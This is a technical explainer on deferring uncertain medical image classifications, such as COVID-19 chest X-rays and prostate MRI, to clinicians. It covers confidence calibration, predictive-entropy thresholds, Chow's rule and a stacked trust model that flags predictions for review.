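# Deferring medical image classifications to clinicians with learned trust in neural network predictions

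## How an image classifier reports its uncertainty and refers a case

In medical image classification, deferral means letting a computer decide some cases and sending the rest to a clinician. The computer uses a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers (weights) that developers fit to labelled examples. The network outputs a diagnosis for each new image, and a rule determines whether to accept that diagnosis or send the image to a clinician.

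Specialists are scarce, especially in smaller hospitals and developing countries, and all networks make errors. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) describe the usual safeguard, which has two stages. The system computes a confidence score for each prediction, then refers cases that score below a threshold to a human.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many regions had too few laboratory tests, so doctors turned to chest imaging, such as X-rays, for patients with suspected infections. Experts who could read the images were also in short supply. *Trust-informed Decision-Making Through An Uncertainty-Aware Stacked Neural Networks Framework* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2024) presents a deferral system for such images, and the system's early steps are typical of the field.

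### From the X-ray to class probabilities

The system first resizes the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. A large network, which other researchers had trained on general image collections such as ImageNet, then converts the pixels into a list of 256 numbers called the feature vector. A radiologist could not interpret the numbers individually, but together they encode shapes and textures, so images with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Gharoun and colleagues judged their X-ray collection too small to train such a network from scratch, so they left the large network unchanged and trained a smaller one on its output. This smaller network converts the vector into two raw scores, one for COVID-19 and one for its absence. The whole chain from pixels to diagnosis is called the base classifier.

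Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into class probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$. Suppose the scores are 2.5 for COVID-19 and −1.0 for no COVID-19. The exponentials are 12.18 and 0.37, and dividing by their sum gives 0.97 and 0.03. The diagnosis is the class with the larger probability, and that larger probability is the simplest confidence score there is.

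Softmax outputs are positive and add up to one for any input, even one unrelated to the classifier's task, so they have the form of probabilities even if they don't match how often the classifier is right. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. They illustrate this with a two-class problem in which a point far from the training data still gets a probability of 1.

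### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

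Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two were close in a much older 5-layer network. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction. Calibration remains difficult with small medical datasets. In *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2022) tested three methods on 522 chest X-rays and found overconfidence with all of them. The best had an expected calibration error of nearly 10 percentage points.

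Deferral also depends on ranking, the order in which a score places cases from most to least likely to be correctly classified. Poor calibration need not affect ranking. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a calibrated classifier, with confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an overconfident one that makes the same predictions but compresses the scores into the range from 0.9 to 1. The compression raises the expected calibration error from 0.02 to 0.45 but keeps the cases in the same order, so both sets of scores separate right from wrong predictions equally well. A hospital could use either classifier if it chose a threshold suited to that classifier's scores. Copying a threshold from one to the other would be a serious mistake, since at a threshold of 0.9 the hospital would refer about nine-tenths of the calibrated classifier's cases and none of the overconfident one's.

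### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

Some X-rays are inherently ambiguous. Early or mild disease may leave only faint marks, and experts hedge about them too. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, note that ordinary radiology reports use words like "probably" and "possible". Asgharnezhad and colleagues cite a figure from the tuberculosis literature that radiologists disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from the data, so more training images of the same sort will not remove it.

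Other X-rays are clear enough to a human but unlike anything in the training set, such as a child's chest when the network was trained on adults. The network's uncertainty about such images is called epistemic. It comes from limited training, and more data can reduce it. For classification, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of training support, in contrast to class overlap.

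Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability may count as data uncertainty or model uncertainty, depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, an X-ray that is ambiguous on its own may no longer be ambiguous once the system also receives a CT scan.

The cause of the network's uncertainty matters to the clinician who receives a deferred case. If the network lacked training on this kind of patient, an experienced reader may be able to make the diagnosis quickly. If the image itself is ambiguous, looking at it again may not help much, and the patient probably needs another test.

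### Averaging over passes or over networks

A single run of the base classifier gives one pair of probabilities but doesn't show how much they depend on chance variation in training. Researchers usually address this by producing many slightly different predictions for the same image and averaging them.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of the network's units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. With dropout on, each pass of the same X-ray runs through a slightly different network and gives slightly different probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani showed that averaging the passes approximates a Bayesian calculation that averages over many plausible settings of the network's weights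 instead of relying on one. The method needs repeated passes but no extra training. Hauke and colleagues ran 30 passes per image, and Gharoun and colleagues ran 100.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built an ensemble by training several networks separately on the same data from different random starting weights, then averaging their probabilities. They recommended five networks as a default. Gharoun and colleagues used 30, with randomly chosen numbers of layers and units, and also tested a version that kept dropout on in all 30.

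The averaging step has the same form in each case. With $M$ passes or networks, the averaged probability of class $c$ is

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^{(m)}$$

Gillis and Trappenberg rate full ensembles as the strongest general method. Separately trained networks arrive at distinct solutions, whereas dropout passes stay close to one trained solution and so tend to differ too little on unfamiliar images. However, five networks need five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as one, and the advantage shrinks once each network is well calibrated. Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, abandoned dropout for a nine-network ensemble after measuring an expected calibration error of 0.7588 with dropout on chest X-rays. An average gap of 76 percentage points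 between confidence and accuracy suggests a fault in that particular build, so it is weak evidence against dropout in general.

The spread between dropout passes reflects limited training data to some degree. Hauke and colleagues trained ten chest X-ray classifiers on nested subsets of one collection, from about 138 images to 137,593, and found that more data reduced the spread at every stage of training. Combining the spread with plain confidence also improved error detection from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong predictions. The gain is statistically solid but small, and it comes from a single hospital's images.

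### Predictive entropy

Gharoun and colleagues reduce the averaged probabilities to one uncertainty score, the predictive entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when each class has half.

Suppose five dropout passes over the X-ray give COVID-19 probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Their average is 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for the other class, and the entropy is

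$$H = -(0.97 \times \log_2 0.97) - (0.03 \times \log_2 0.03) = 0.043 + 0.152 \approx 0.19$$

Most of the entropy comes from the unlikely class, so even a small chance of error raises it considerably. Most people would still call a prediction with an entropy of 0.19 confident.

Averaging the passes hides how much they differ. If 100 passes all give 0.97, the entropy of their average is 0.19, and it is the same if 97 passes give nearly 1 and three give nearly 0. The uncertainty comes from a slightly ambiguous image in the first case and from conflicting, near-certain predictions in the second. A standard formula separates the two by taking the average entropy of the individual passes as the data part and the rest of the total, called mutual information, as the model part. The data part is then 0.19 and the model part 0 for the uniform passes, while for the split passes the data part is about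 0 and the model part about 0.19.

The split is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. It is exact only if the individual models are calibrated (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*). Gillis and Trappenberg describe cases in which the model part is low even though the networks disagree. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators of the model part perform close to chance when the data are very ambiguous. Gharoun and colleagues use the undivided total, so a high score in their system doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the image or the training.

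### An entropy threshold is a probability threshold

The designer picks an entropy threshold, τ, to turn the score into a decision. A prediction counts as confident if its predictive entropy is τ or less. Gharoun and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 0.4.

With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the larger averaged probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so it adds no information to that probability. Accepting cases with entropy up to τ = 0.1 is the same as accepting those whose larger probability is about 0.987 or above. The cut-off is about 0.994 at τ = 0.05 and about 0.92 at τ = 0.4. The X-ray at 0.97 fails the test at τ = 0.1 and just passes at τ = 0.2. With three or more classes, the largest probability no longer determines the entropy, because the remaining probability can lie with one other class or several.

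The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which papers often leave out. Gharoun and colleagues print "log" with no base. They also state that their score ranges from 0 to 1, which for two classes implies base 2. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 0.693, and that is the top of the range in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), although it labels one of its averages in bits, the base-2 unit. The same τ is noticeably more lenient in natural logarithms:

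| Entropy threshold τ | Lowest accepted probability, base 2 | Lowest accepted probability, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.979 |
| 0.2 | 0.969 | 0.949 |
| 0.3 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| 0.4 | 0.921 | 0.863 |

If the base classifier were perfectly calibrated, the base-2 column would also give the maximum chance that an accepted prediction is wrong. At τ = 0.1, that maximum would be 1.3%. These limits do not hold if the classifier is overconfident, and overconfidence cannot be detected from the value of τ.

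### Accepting, deferring and what each mistake costs

The ordinary rule accepts confident predictions and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone, and the review rate is the share that goes to a clinician, so the two add up to one. If a hospital runs 1,000 X-rays through the system and 480 go to radiologists, coverage is 52% and the review rate is 48%. Lowering τ makes the rule stricter, so coverage falls and the review rate rises.

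Where to set τ depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the system accepts a false "no COVID-19", the patient goes home untreated and may infect others, and Gharoun and colleagues note that a missed disease can mean missing the best time to treat it. An unnecessary review takes only a few minutes of a specialist's time, but this adds up over thousands of cases. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, similarly complains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check every detection to work out which ones are false.

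The decision to defer a case should depend on how harmful each kind of error would be, as an example with invented figures shows. Assume that the reviewing clinician always gets the diagnosis right. The system should then defer whenever the chance of an error, multiplied by its harm, exceeds the burden of a review. If a missed infection is as bad as 50 unnecessary reviews, the system should defer a "no COVID-19" prediction once its chance of being wrong exceeds 2%. If a false alarm is only as bad as 10 reviews, the limit for a "COVID-19" prediction is 10%. An averaged probability of 0.97, taken at face value, leaves a 3% chance of error, so the system should defer a "no COVID-19" prediction but accept a "COVID-19" prediction. Predictive entropy is 0.19 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

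### Four possible cases

Asgharnezhad and colleagues sort predictions by whether they are right and by whether their entropy passes the threshold:

| | Confident (entropy τ or less) | Uncertain (entropy above τ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Accepted, correctly | Deferred without need |
| **Wrong** | Accepted: a confident error | Deferred, and a clinician can correct it |

Two X-rays of patients without COVID-19, each passed 200 times through a network with dropout on, illustrate the table. The network diagnosed one correctly, with an entropy of 0.17, and the other incorrectly, with an entropy of 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 accepts the correct diagnosis and defers the incorrect one, as intended.

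The same threshold worked less well across their test images. It flagged 83% of the wrong predictions with either dropout or an ensemble, and 78% with the two combined, so it missed roughly a fifth of the errors. Most of the flags were also unnecessary, because only 12% to 19% of the flagged predictions were wrong. These percentages are rough, since at about 94% accuracy a test set of some 130 X-rays contains only about eight errors.

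Asgharnezhad and colleagues call the confident error the worst of the four outcomes, and an entropy threshold cannot detect it. Entropy depends only on the averaged probabilities, not on the true diagnosis. A right prediction at 0.995 and a wrong one at 0.995 both have an entropy of about 0.045, so any τ that defers the wrong one also defers the right one. Telling them apart requires information besides the entropy. Gharoun and colleagues look for it in the feature vector, which they pass to a second network, the trust model, along with the entropy score.

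## Why a fixed threshold lets confident errors through

Thresholds are not the cause of confident errors. If a system had the true probability that each of its predictions was right, the best possible rule would be to accept every case above some cut-off and defer the rest. C. K. Chow worked this out in 1957 for character-recognition machines, and engineers call it Chow's rule.

The rule comes from comparing two costs. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, charges nothing for a right prediction, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount $r$ for a deferral. If a prediction has a true probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $1-p$ on average, so accepting is at least as cheap as deferring when

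$$p \ge 1 - r$$

The earlier 2% limit for "no COVID-19" predictions is this rule with $r = 0.02$.

At the same coverage, no rule has fewer expected errors than a threshold on the chance that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a rule accepts an X-ray with a 90% chance of a right diagnosis and defers one with a 95% chance. Swapping them lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of reviews. Once no such swap remains, the rule is a threshold.

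Chow's proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a hospital has only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the guarantee fails when the estimates contain errors.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, extend the result to any fixed classifier, however poor. They consider the expected loss from the classifier's prediction on each image, which is the chance of an error if all errors are equally harmful. A hospital might assign a fixed loss to each review and minimise the total expected loss. It might instead cap the error rate among accepted cases and accept as many as it can, or fix the number of reviews and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule for all three goals is to accept the images whose expected loss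 is below a threshold. The goal affects only where the threshold lies and what happens to images exactly on it.

This rule uses the expected loss only to rank the images. Any other score that ranks them the same way works equally well, provided the hospital adjusts the threshold to the new scale. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score.

Gharoun and colleagues call comparing uncertainty with a fixed threshold "inherently insufficient" for detecting confident errors. That is true of predictive entropy, but the problem is how entropy ranks the cases. Their trust model also needs a threshold to turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no flag, so it can improve on entropy only by ranking the cases better.

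Such a score can be learned, at least in principle. Franc and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's loss on each image, penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss. If the classifier is wrong on a tenth of the images with a certain appearance, the prediction that minimises this penalty is 0.1, their error rate. This guarantee holds for unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, so a score learned from a limited set of X-rays may still rank images in the wrong order.

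### Two confident errors among ten cases

The table uses ten invented X-rays to show the effect of a poor ordering, listing them from the most to the least confident prediction. Confidence is the larger of the two averaged probabilities.

| Case | Diagnosis | Confidence | Entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | COVID-19 | 0.998 | 0.02 | Right |
| B | No COVID-19 | 0.996 | 0.04 | Right |
| C | No COVID-19 | 0.990 | 0.08 | **Wrong** |
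| D | COVID-19 | 0.985 | 0.11 | Right |
| E | No COVID-19 | 0.980 | 0.14 | **Wrong** |
| F | COVID-19 | 0.960 | 0.24 | Right |
| G | COVID-19 | 0.930 | 0.37 | Right |
| H | No COVID-19 | 0.880 | 0.53 | Right |
| I | COVID-19 | 0.750 | 0.81 | **Wrong** |
| J | No COVID-19 | 0.600 | 0.97 | **Wrong** |

Entropy works well for I and J, which any reasonable threshold defers. The problem is C and E, which are missed infections but rank above several correct diagnoses. The next table applies the five thresholds that Gharoun and colleagues tried.

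| Entropy threshold τ | Cases accepted | Errors accepted | Right predictions deferred | Errors as a share of accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 29% |

A cautious hospital might tighten the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. Its clinicians would then review two more X-rays, F and G, which the classifier had diagnosed correctly. The two confident errors would still get through and would make up a larger share of the accepted cases. To defer both errors, the hospital would need a threshold below 0.08, which would also defer four of the six correct predictions.

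Researchers often summarise a ranking like this by the area under the curve for finding errors. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The ten cases contain 24 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, and the right one ranks higher in 17 of them, so the area is 0.71. Most of those 17 pairs include I or J. The area can therefore be fairly high even when there are errors at the top of the list, where a hospital would accept them.

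### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

The simplest way to change the order in which cases are deferred is to use a different threshold for each diagnosis. Fumera and colleagues consider a classifier whose estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts doubtful cases from the first class and rejects sound ones from the second. A stricter threshold for the first class and a looser one for the second can correct both mistakes, which no single threshold can do.

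Both confident errors among the ten X-rays are "no COVID-19" diagnoses. If the hospital requires a confidence of 0.995 for that diagnosis and 0.9 for "COVID-19", it accepts A, B, D, F and G. All five are correct, and H is the only correct prediction it defers. The hospital can set separate thresholds without building anything, and they also let it account for the unequal harms of missed infections and false alarms.

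However, this works only because B, which is right, has a slightly higher confidence (0.996) than C, which is wrong (0.990). If their confidences were reversed, no threshold for "no COVID-19" could accept B and defer C, because separate thresholds can accept a less confident prediction and defer a more confident one only when the two diagnoses differ.

Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five kinds of land cover. With up to 20% of pixels rejected, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one. But they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. On the data used to choose them, separate thresholds can always do at least as well as a single one, because they can all be set to the same value. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the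 gain on new images.

### Why recalibration does not help

The ten X-rays have an average confidence of 0.91, but only six diagnoses are right. An obvious response is to correct the overconfidence. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant $T$ before softmax. With two classes, the confidence becomes

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two raw scores. For an averaged probability $p$, the equivalent gap is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A value of $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, but a case with a larger gap always keeps the larger confidence.

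Setting $T$ to 2 lowers the confidence of case C from 0.99 to 0.91 and raises its entropy from 0.08 to 0.44. A hospital that kept its threshold at 0.4 would now defer both confident errors, but it would also defer D, F, G and H, whose predictions are all correct. Only A and B would still pass, and the hospital could have had the same result without changing $T$ by lowering the threshold to 0.05.

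*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that, in general, rescaling confidence scores without changing their order leaves the same cases accepted at the same coverage. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, the calibrated classifier and its overconfident copy differ greatly in calibration error, but both have an area under the curve of 0.82 for finding errors.

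In the simulation, the calibrated classifier's confidence is the true probability of being right, so Chow's rule applies and no other score could be expected to achieve an area above 0.82. The area is well below 1 because a fifth of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

A calibrated score can be useless for deferral. If the classifier gave all ten X-rays a confidence of 0.6, it would be perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten diagnoses are right, but the scores would give no reason to defer one case before another.

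There are exceptions with three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one case has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. Raising $T$ from 1 to 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case now has the higher confidence. Such swaps occur only with a particular pattern among the less likely classes, and the effect is usually small. Even with two classes, rescaling each dropout pass before averaging can change the order, because the average depends on how the passes' outputs are spread.

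Some calibration methods make the ranking of cases by confidence worse. Histogram binning divides confidences into ranges and gives every case in a range the same confidence. Those cases are then tied, so a hospital that can review only some of them has to pick at random.

Rabanser and Papernot compared corrections on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using networks of three sizes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left accuracy at a given coverage largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved deferral most, because averaging separately trained networks does reorder the cases by confidence.

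### How far a classifier falls short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot measure a deferral system against an ideal one that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If the base classifier is right on a share $a$ of all cases, the ideal accuracy among accepted cases at coverage $c$ is

$$\text{ideal accuracy}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

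Up to coverage $a$, there are enough right predictions to fill all the places. Beyond that, every further case is an error.

For the ten X-rays, $a$ is 0.6. At 60% coverage, the ideal system accepts six correct predictions, while the entropy threshold accepts four correct and two wrong, for an accuracy of 67%. At 70% coverage, even the ideal system has to accept one error, so its accuracy is 86%, compared with 71% for the threshold. The difference in accuracy is the selective classification gap, which is 33 percentage points at 60% coverage and 14 at 70%.

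The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. A hospital that considers missed infections worse than false alarms would need a different ideal, which Rabanser and Papernot leave to future work.

They trace the gap to five sources, and a trust model can directly reduce only one of them:

| Source of the gap | What it means for chest X-rays | Can a trust model reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Patients with similar X-rays have different true diagnoses | No |
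| Model capacity | The base classifier is too simple to make the best diagnosis the image allows | No, since the diagnoses stay the same |
| Ranking | Some wrong predictions have higher confidence than right ones | Yes |
| Sample size | Too few images are available to set the threshold or measure accuracy precisely | No, and the trust model needs labelled cases of its own |
| Shift and optimisation | New images differ from the training images, or training stopped short of the best weights | Not reliably |

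Sample size matters even when the order is good. If a hospital sets its threshold on 100 validation images and aims for 60% coverage, actual coverage will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for 1,000 images.

Rabanser and Papernot present the five terms as an error budget whose sum limits the gap. They acknowledge that the terms interact. For example, a larger network often makes fewer errors and also ranks its predictions better. Their formula for the capacity term is also odd, because it compares the chance that a prediction is right with the chance that the true label is positive. A correct and certain "no COVID-19" diagnosis therefore counts as a large shortfall. The five terms are more useful as a list of causes than as quantities to add up.

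Another invented example shows how a second network could improve the ranking. Suppose a calibrated base classifier gives 700 X-rays a confidence of 0.97, and 679 of the diagnoses are right. Fixed machines took 600 of the X-rays, with patients standing, and the classifier is wrong on 6 of them. Portable machines took the other 100 at the bedside, and it is wrong on 15. A threshold on confidence must accept or defer all 700. A trust model that can recognise bedside images from the feature vector could defer only those 100, leaving 6 errors instead of 21.

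The base classifier in this example is calibrated on average but not within each group. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a theoretical result showing that a separate model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does only if the classifier is miscalibrated within groups that model can recognise.

To look for this advantage in practice, they trained a classifier on 80% of the training images, then used the remaining 20% to train a small network that predicts errors from the classifier's 512 internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over plain confidence grew considerably as the classifier trained, and it grew further on photographs of 196 types of car. The advantage barely changed on CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, or when the classifier was an ensemble.

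Rabanser and Papernot take a flat line to mean that confidence already ranks the cases well. But they plot only the change since the first round of training, so an advantage that was there from the start could also produce a flat line. The results are consistent with the idea that a trust model helps a single network more than an ensemble, but they do not establish it. They also do not show that medical images behave like photographs, and Bernhardt and colleagues found no advanced score that consistently beat plain confidence on medical images.

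### Errors that the image cannot reveal

Some infected patients have X-rays that look normal. Suppose 100 patients have indistinguishable X-rays and three of them have COVID-19. If the base classifier diagnoses "no COVID-19" for all 100 with a confidence of 0.97, its confidence matches its accuracy, but any threshold that accepts 0.97 lets the three wrong diagnoses through.

If 100 patients have identical images and three of them have an infection, a second network can't find those three. Any score computed from the image will be the same for all 100, apart from random variation between dropout passes. The hospital can accept the network's prediction for all 100 and miss the three infections, or defer all 100 to a clinician, who may also miss them without other information, such as a laboratory test or the patient's symptoms.

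The ideal accuracy formula does not account for this limit. It is based on a score that can identify every error, so it counts these three as avoidable. A real system may therefore have a large gap even when its ranking is as good as the images allow.

The trust model that Gharoun and colleagues use is more limited because it works from the same feature vector as the base classifier. It has no additional information about the patient and can only make better use of what the vector contains. If the large pretrained network lost a faint shadow when it converted the X-ray into 256 numbers, both later networks will miss it, even if a radiologist would have seen it.

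### A fixed threshold on prostate MRI

Fixed thresholds remain in current use. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, applied one to 2,303 image slices from 410 patients at a hospital in Guiyang, China. Their network decides whether a slice shows a prostate cancer above a set grade of severity. They ran each slice through it 50 times with dropout on, averaged the results for the diagnosis, and computed a confidence score from the variance $D$ between passes:

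$$C = 1 - \frac{D}{0.25}$$

The largest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when half the passes give 0 and half give 1. The system accepts a slice if $C$ is at least 0.8, which allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.22 across passes. The score measures only how closely the passes agree, so if all 50 gave a cancer probability of 0.55, the confidence would be 1, although the diagnosis would be little better than a guess.

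The threshold accepted 80.8% of the slices:

| | Accepted (1,861 slices) | Deferred (442 slices) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,760 | 65 |
| False alarm | 99 | 251 |
| Missed cancer | 2 | 126 |

Accuracy rose from 79% on all slices to 94.6% on the accepted ones. The threshold deferred 126 of the 128 missed cancers, the more dangerous kind of error, but let 99 of the 350 false alarms through. That left 101 confident errors, about one in every 18 accepted slices.

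At that coverage, 36 of these errors were unavoidable, because the network was right on only 1,825 slices in total and the system accepted 1,861. The other 65 come from imperfect ranking or from ambiguity in the images. Each of those 65 took the place of a correct prediction, so the system also deferred 65 correct predictions.

The network was right on only 15% of the 442 deferred slices, so reversing its diagnosis on all of them would have made 377 right. Low confidence should bring accuracy down towards the 50% expected from tossing a coin, not far below it, so these figures may reflect a fault in the network or in the counting. They are weak evidence that variance between dropout passes finds errors this well in general.

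Hao and colleagues also report that the model's 94.6% accuracy on the 1,861 accepted slices exceeded a senior radiologist's 90.8%. However, the radiologist's figure covers all the slices, including the ones the system deferred, and the model's accuracy on the full set was 79%. A fair comparison would need the radiologist's accuracy on the accepted slices.

Performance could well be worse on new patients, because Hao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 through repeated experiments and had no separate group of patients to test it on. They also counted errors by slice, not by patient. Patients had between five and six slices on average, so the 99 false alarms could mean that a hospital would wrongly send a few dozen people for further tests, or nearly a hundred.

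## How a second network learns when to trust the first

The trust model adapts stacking, a method in which one model learns from the outputs of others. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) tested stacking on reading English aloud, where a program is given seven letters and predicts the sound of the middle one. Wolpert built three simple predictors that were each given only one of the letters. On their own, they were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time. A second-level model given only their three predictions was right 88% of the time, because each prediction carried information about a different letter.

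The second-level model has to learn from guesses about cases the predictors haven't seen. A predictor that has memorised a case will guess it correctly, even if it does badly on new ones. Wolpert therefore left out one case at a time, trained the predictors on the rest and recorded their guesses for the missing case. Those guesses, paired with the right answers, became the second-level model's training set.

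Ting and Witten (2011) found in *Issues in Stacked Generalization* that stacking works better for classification when the second-level model receives class probabilities instead of only the predicted class. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same diagnosis, but the diagnosis at 0.99 is normally much more likely to be right. With probabilities as inputs, a linear second-level model beat the best single predictor on nine of ten datasets and tied with it on the other.

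Wolpert also described stacking with a single predictor, which is closer to the trust model. In this version, the second-level model learns how far off the predictor's guess was for each left-out case. For a new case, the system subtracts half the estimated error from the guess. On curves from random cubic polynomials, the uncorrected predictor's squared error was on average 1.9 times the corrected predictor's.

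Gharoun and colleagues' trust model also learns from the predictor's errors, but it only determines whether the hospital should accept the diagnosis and does not correct it.

### From training images to a trust flag

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the base classifier on the feature vectors of the training X-rays, using the known diagnoses.
2. Run the same X-rays through the trained base classifier and record each diagnosis with its predictive entropy.
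3. Compare each diagnosis with the known answer and label the case 1 (trustworthy) or 0 (untrustworthy).
4. Train the trust model to predict this label from 257 numbers: the 256 in the feature vector, plus the entropy.
5. For a new X-ray, output the base classifier's diagnosis together with the trust model's flag. The hospital accepts the diagnosis if the flag is 1 and sends the case to a clinician if it is 0.

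The trust model is an ordinary network of a few layers. Its inputs do not include the diagnosis, and the entropy does not indicate it, because equally confident predictions for and against COVID-19 have the same entropy. If "no COVID-19" diagnoses are wrong more often, the trust model can use that fact only by inferring the diagnosis from the feature vector. This may well be possible, since the base classifier made its diagnosis from the same vector. Still, adding the COVID-19 probability as an input would have taken almost no effort.

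### The labelling rule

A case counts as trustworthy only if the diagnosis is right and the entropy is low:

$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the diagnosis is right and its entropy is at most } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Four of the ten invented X-rays from the previous section cover all the combinations. With τ = 0.1, their labels are:

| Case | Diagnosis | Entropy | Label under this rule | Label by correctness alone |
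|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Wrong | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| F | Right | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| J | Wrong | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The trust model is meant to catch confident errors like case C. Case F is more debatable because the trust model learns to defer it even though the diagnosis is correct and has a probability of 0.96. Gharoun and colleagues intend this and call the approach conservative.

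As a result, a trust model that learned the rule perfectly would defer every case that the entropy threshold defers, plus the confident errors that the threshold accepts. At the same τ, it would send at least as many cases for review as the threshold alone, so any comparison between the two has to account for the difference in review rate.

With a looser τ, the trust model has more errors to filter out. At τ = 0.1, the entropy threshold accepts A, B and C, while a perfect trust model accepts only A and B. At τ = 0.4, the threshold accepts seven cases, two of them wrong, and a perfect trust model accepts the five correct ones. Accepting the five cases with the lowest entropy instead would still include both errors.

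Setting τ to 1, the highest possible entropy, would leave correctness as the only test. Gharoun and colleagues go no higher than 0.4, so they always label a correct diagnosis untrustworthy if its probability is below about 0.92.

### How much of the label the entropy gives away

The trust model receives the entropy as an input, and the label depends on whether that entropy is above τ. Much of the task is therefore just a comparison of one input with a fixed number. Suppose a base classifier diagnoses 1,000 X-rays, with τ = 0.1:

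| | Entropy at most 0.1 | Entropy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 470 (label 1) | 440 (label 0) |
| **Wrong** | 10 (label 0) | 80 (label 0) |

A trust model that learned only to compare the entropy with 0.1 would match the label in 990 of the 1,000 cases. But it would accept all ten confident errors, as the plain threshold does.

The problem would not show in the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen trustworthy case scores higher than a randomly chosen untrustworthy one. Every trustworthy case has lower entropy, and so a higher score, than 520 of the 530 untrustworthy ones, so the area is at least 0.98. It is 0.99 if the ten confident errors are spread evenly among the accepted cases.

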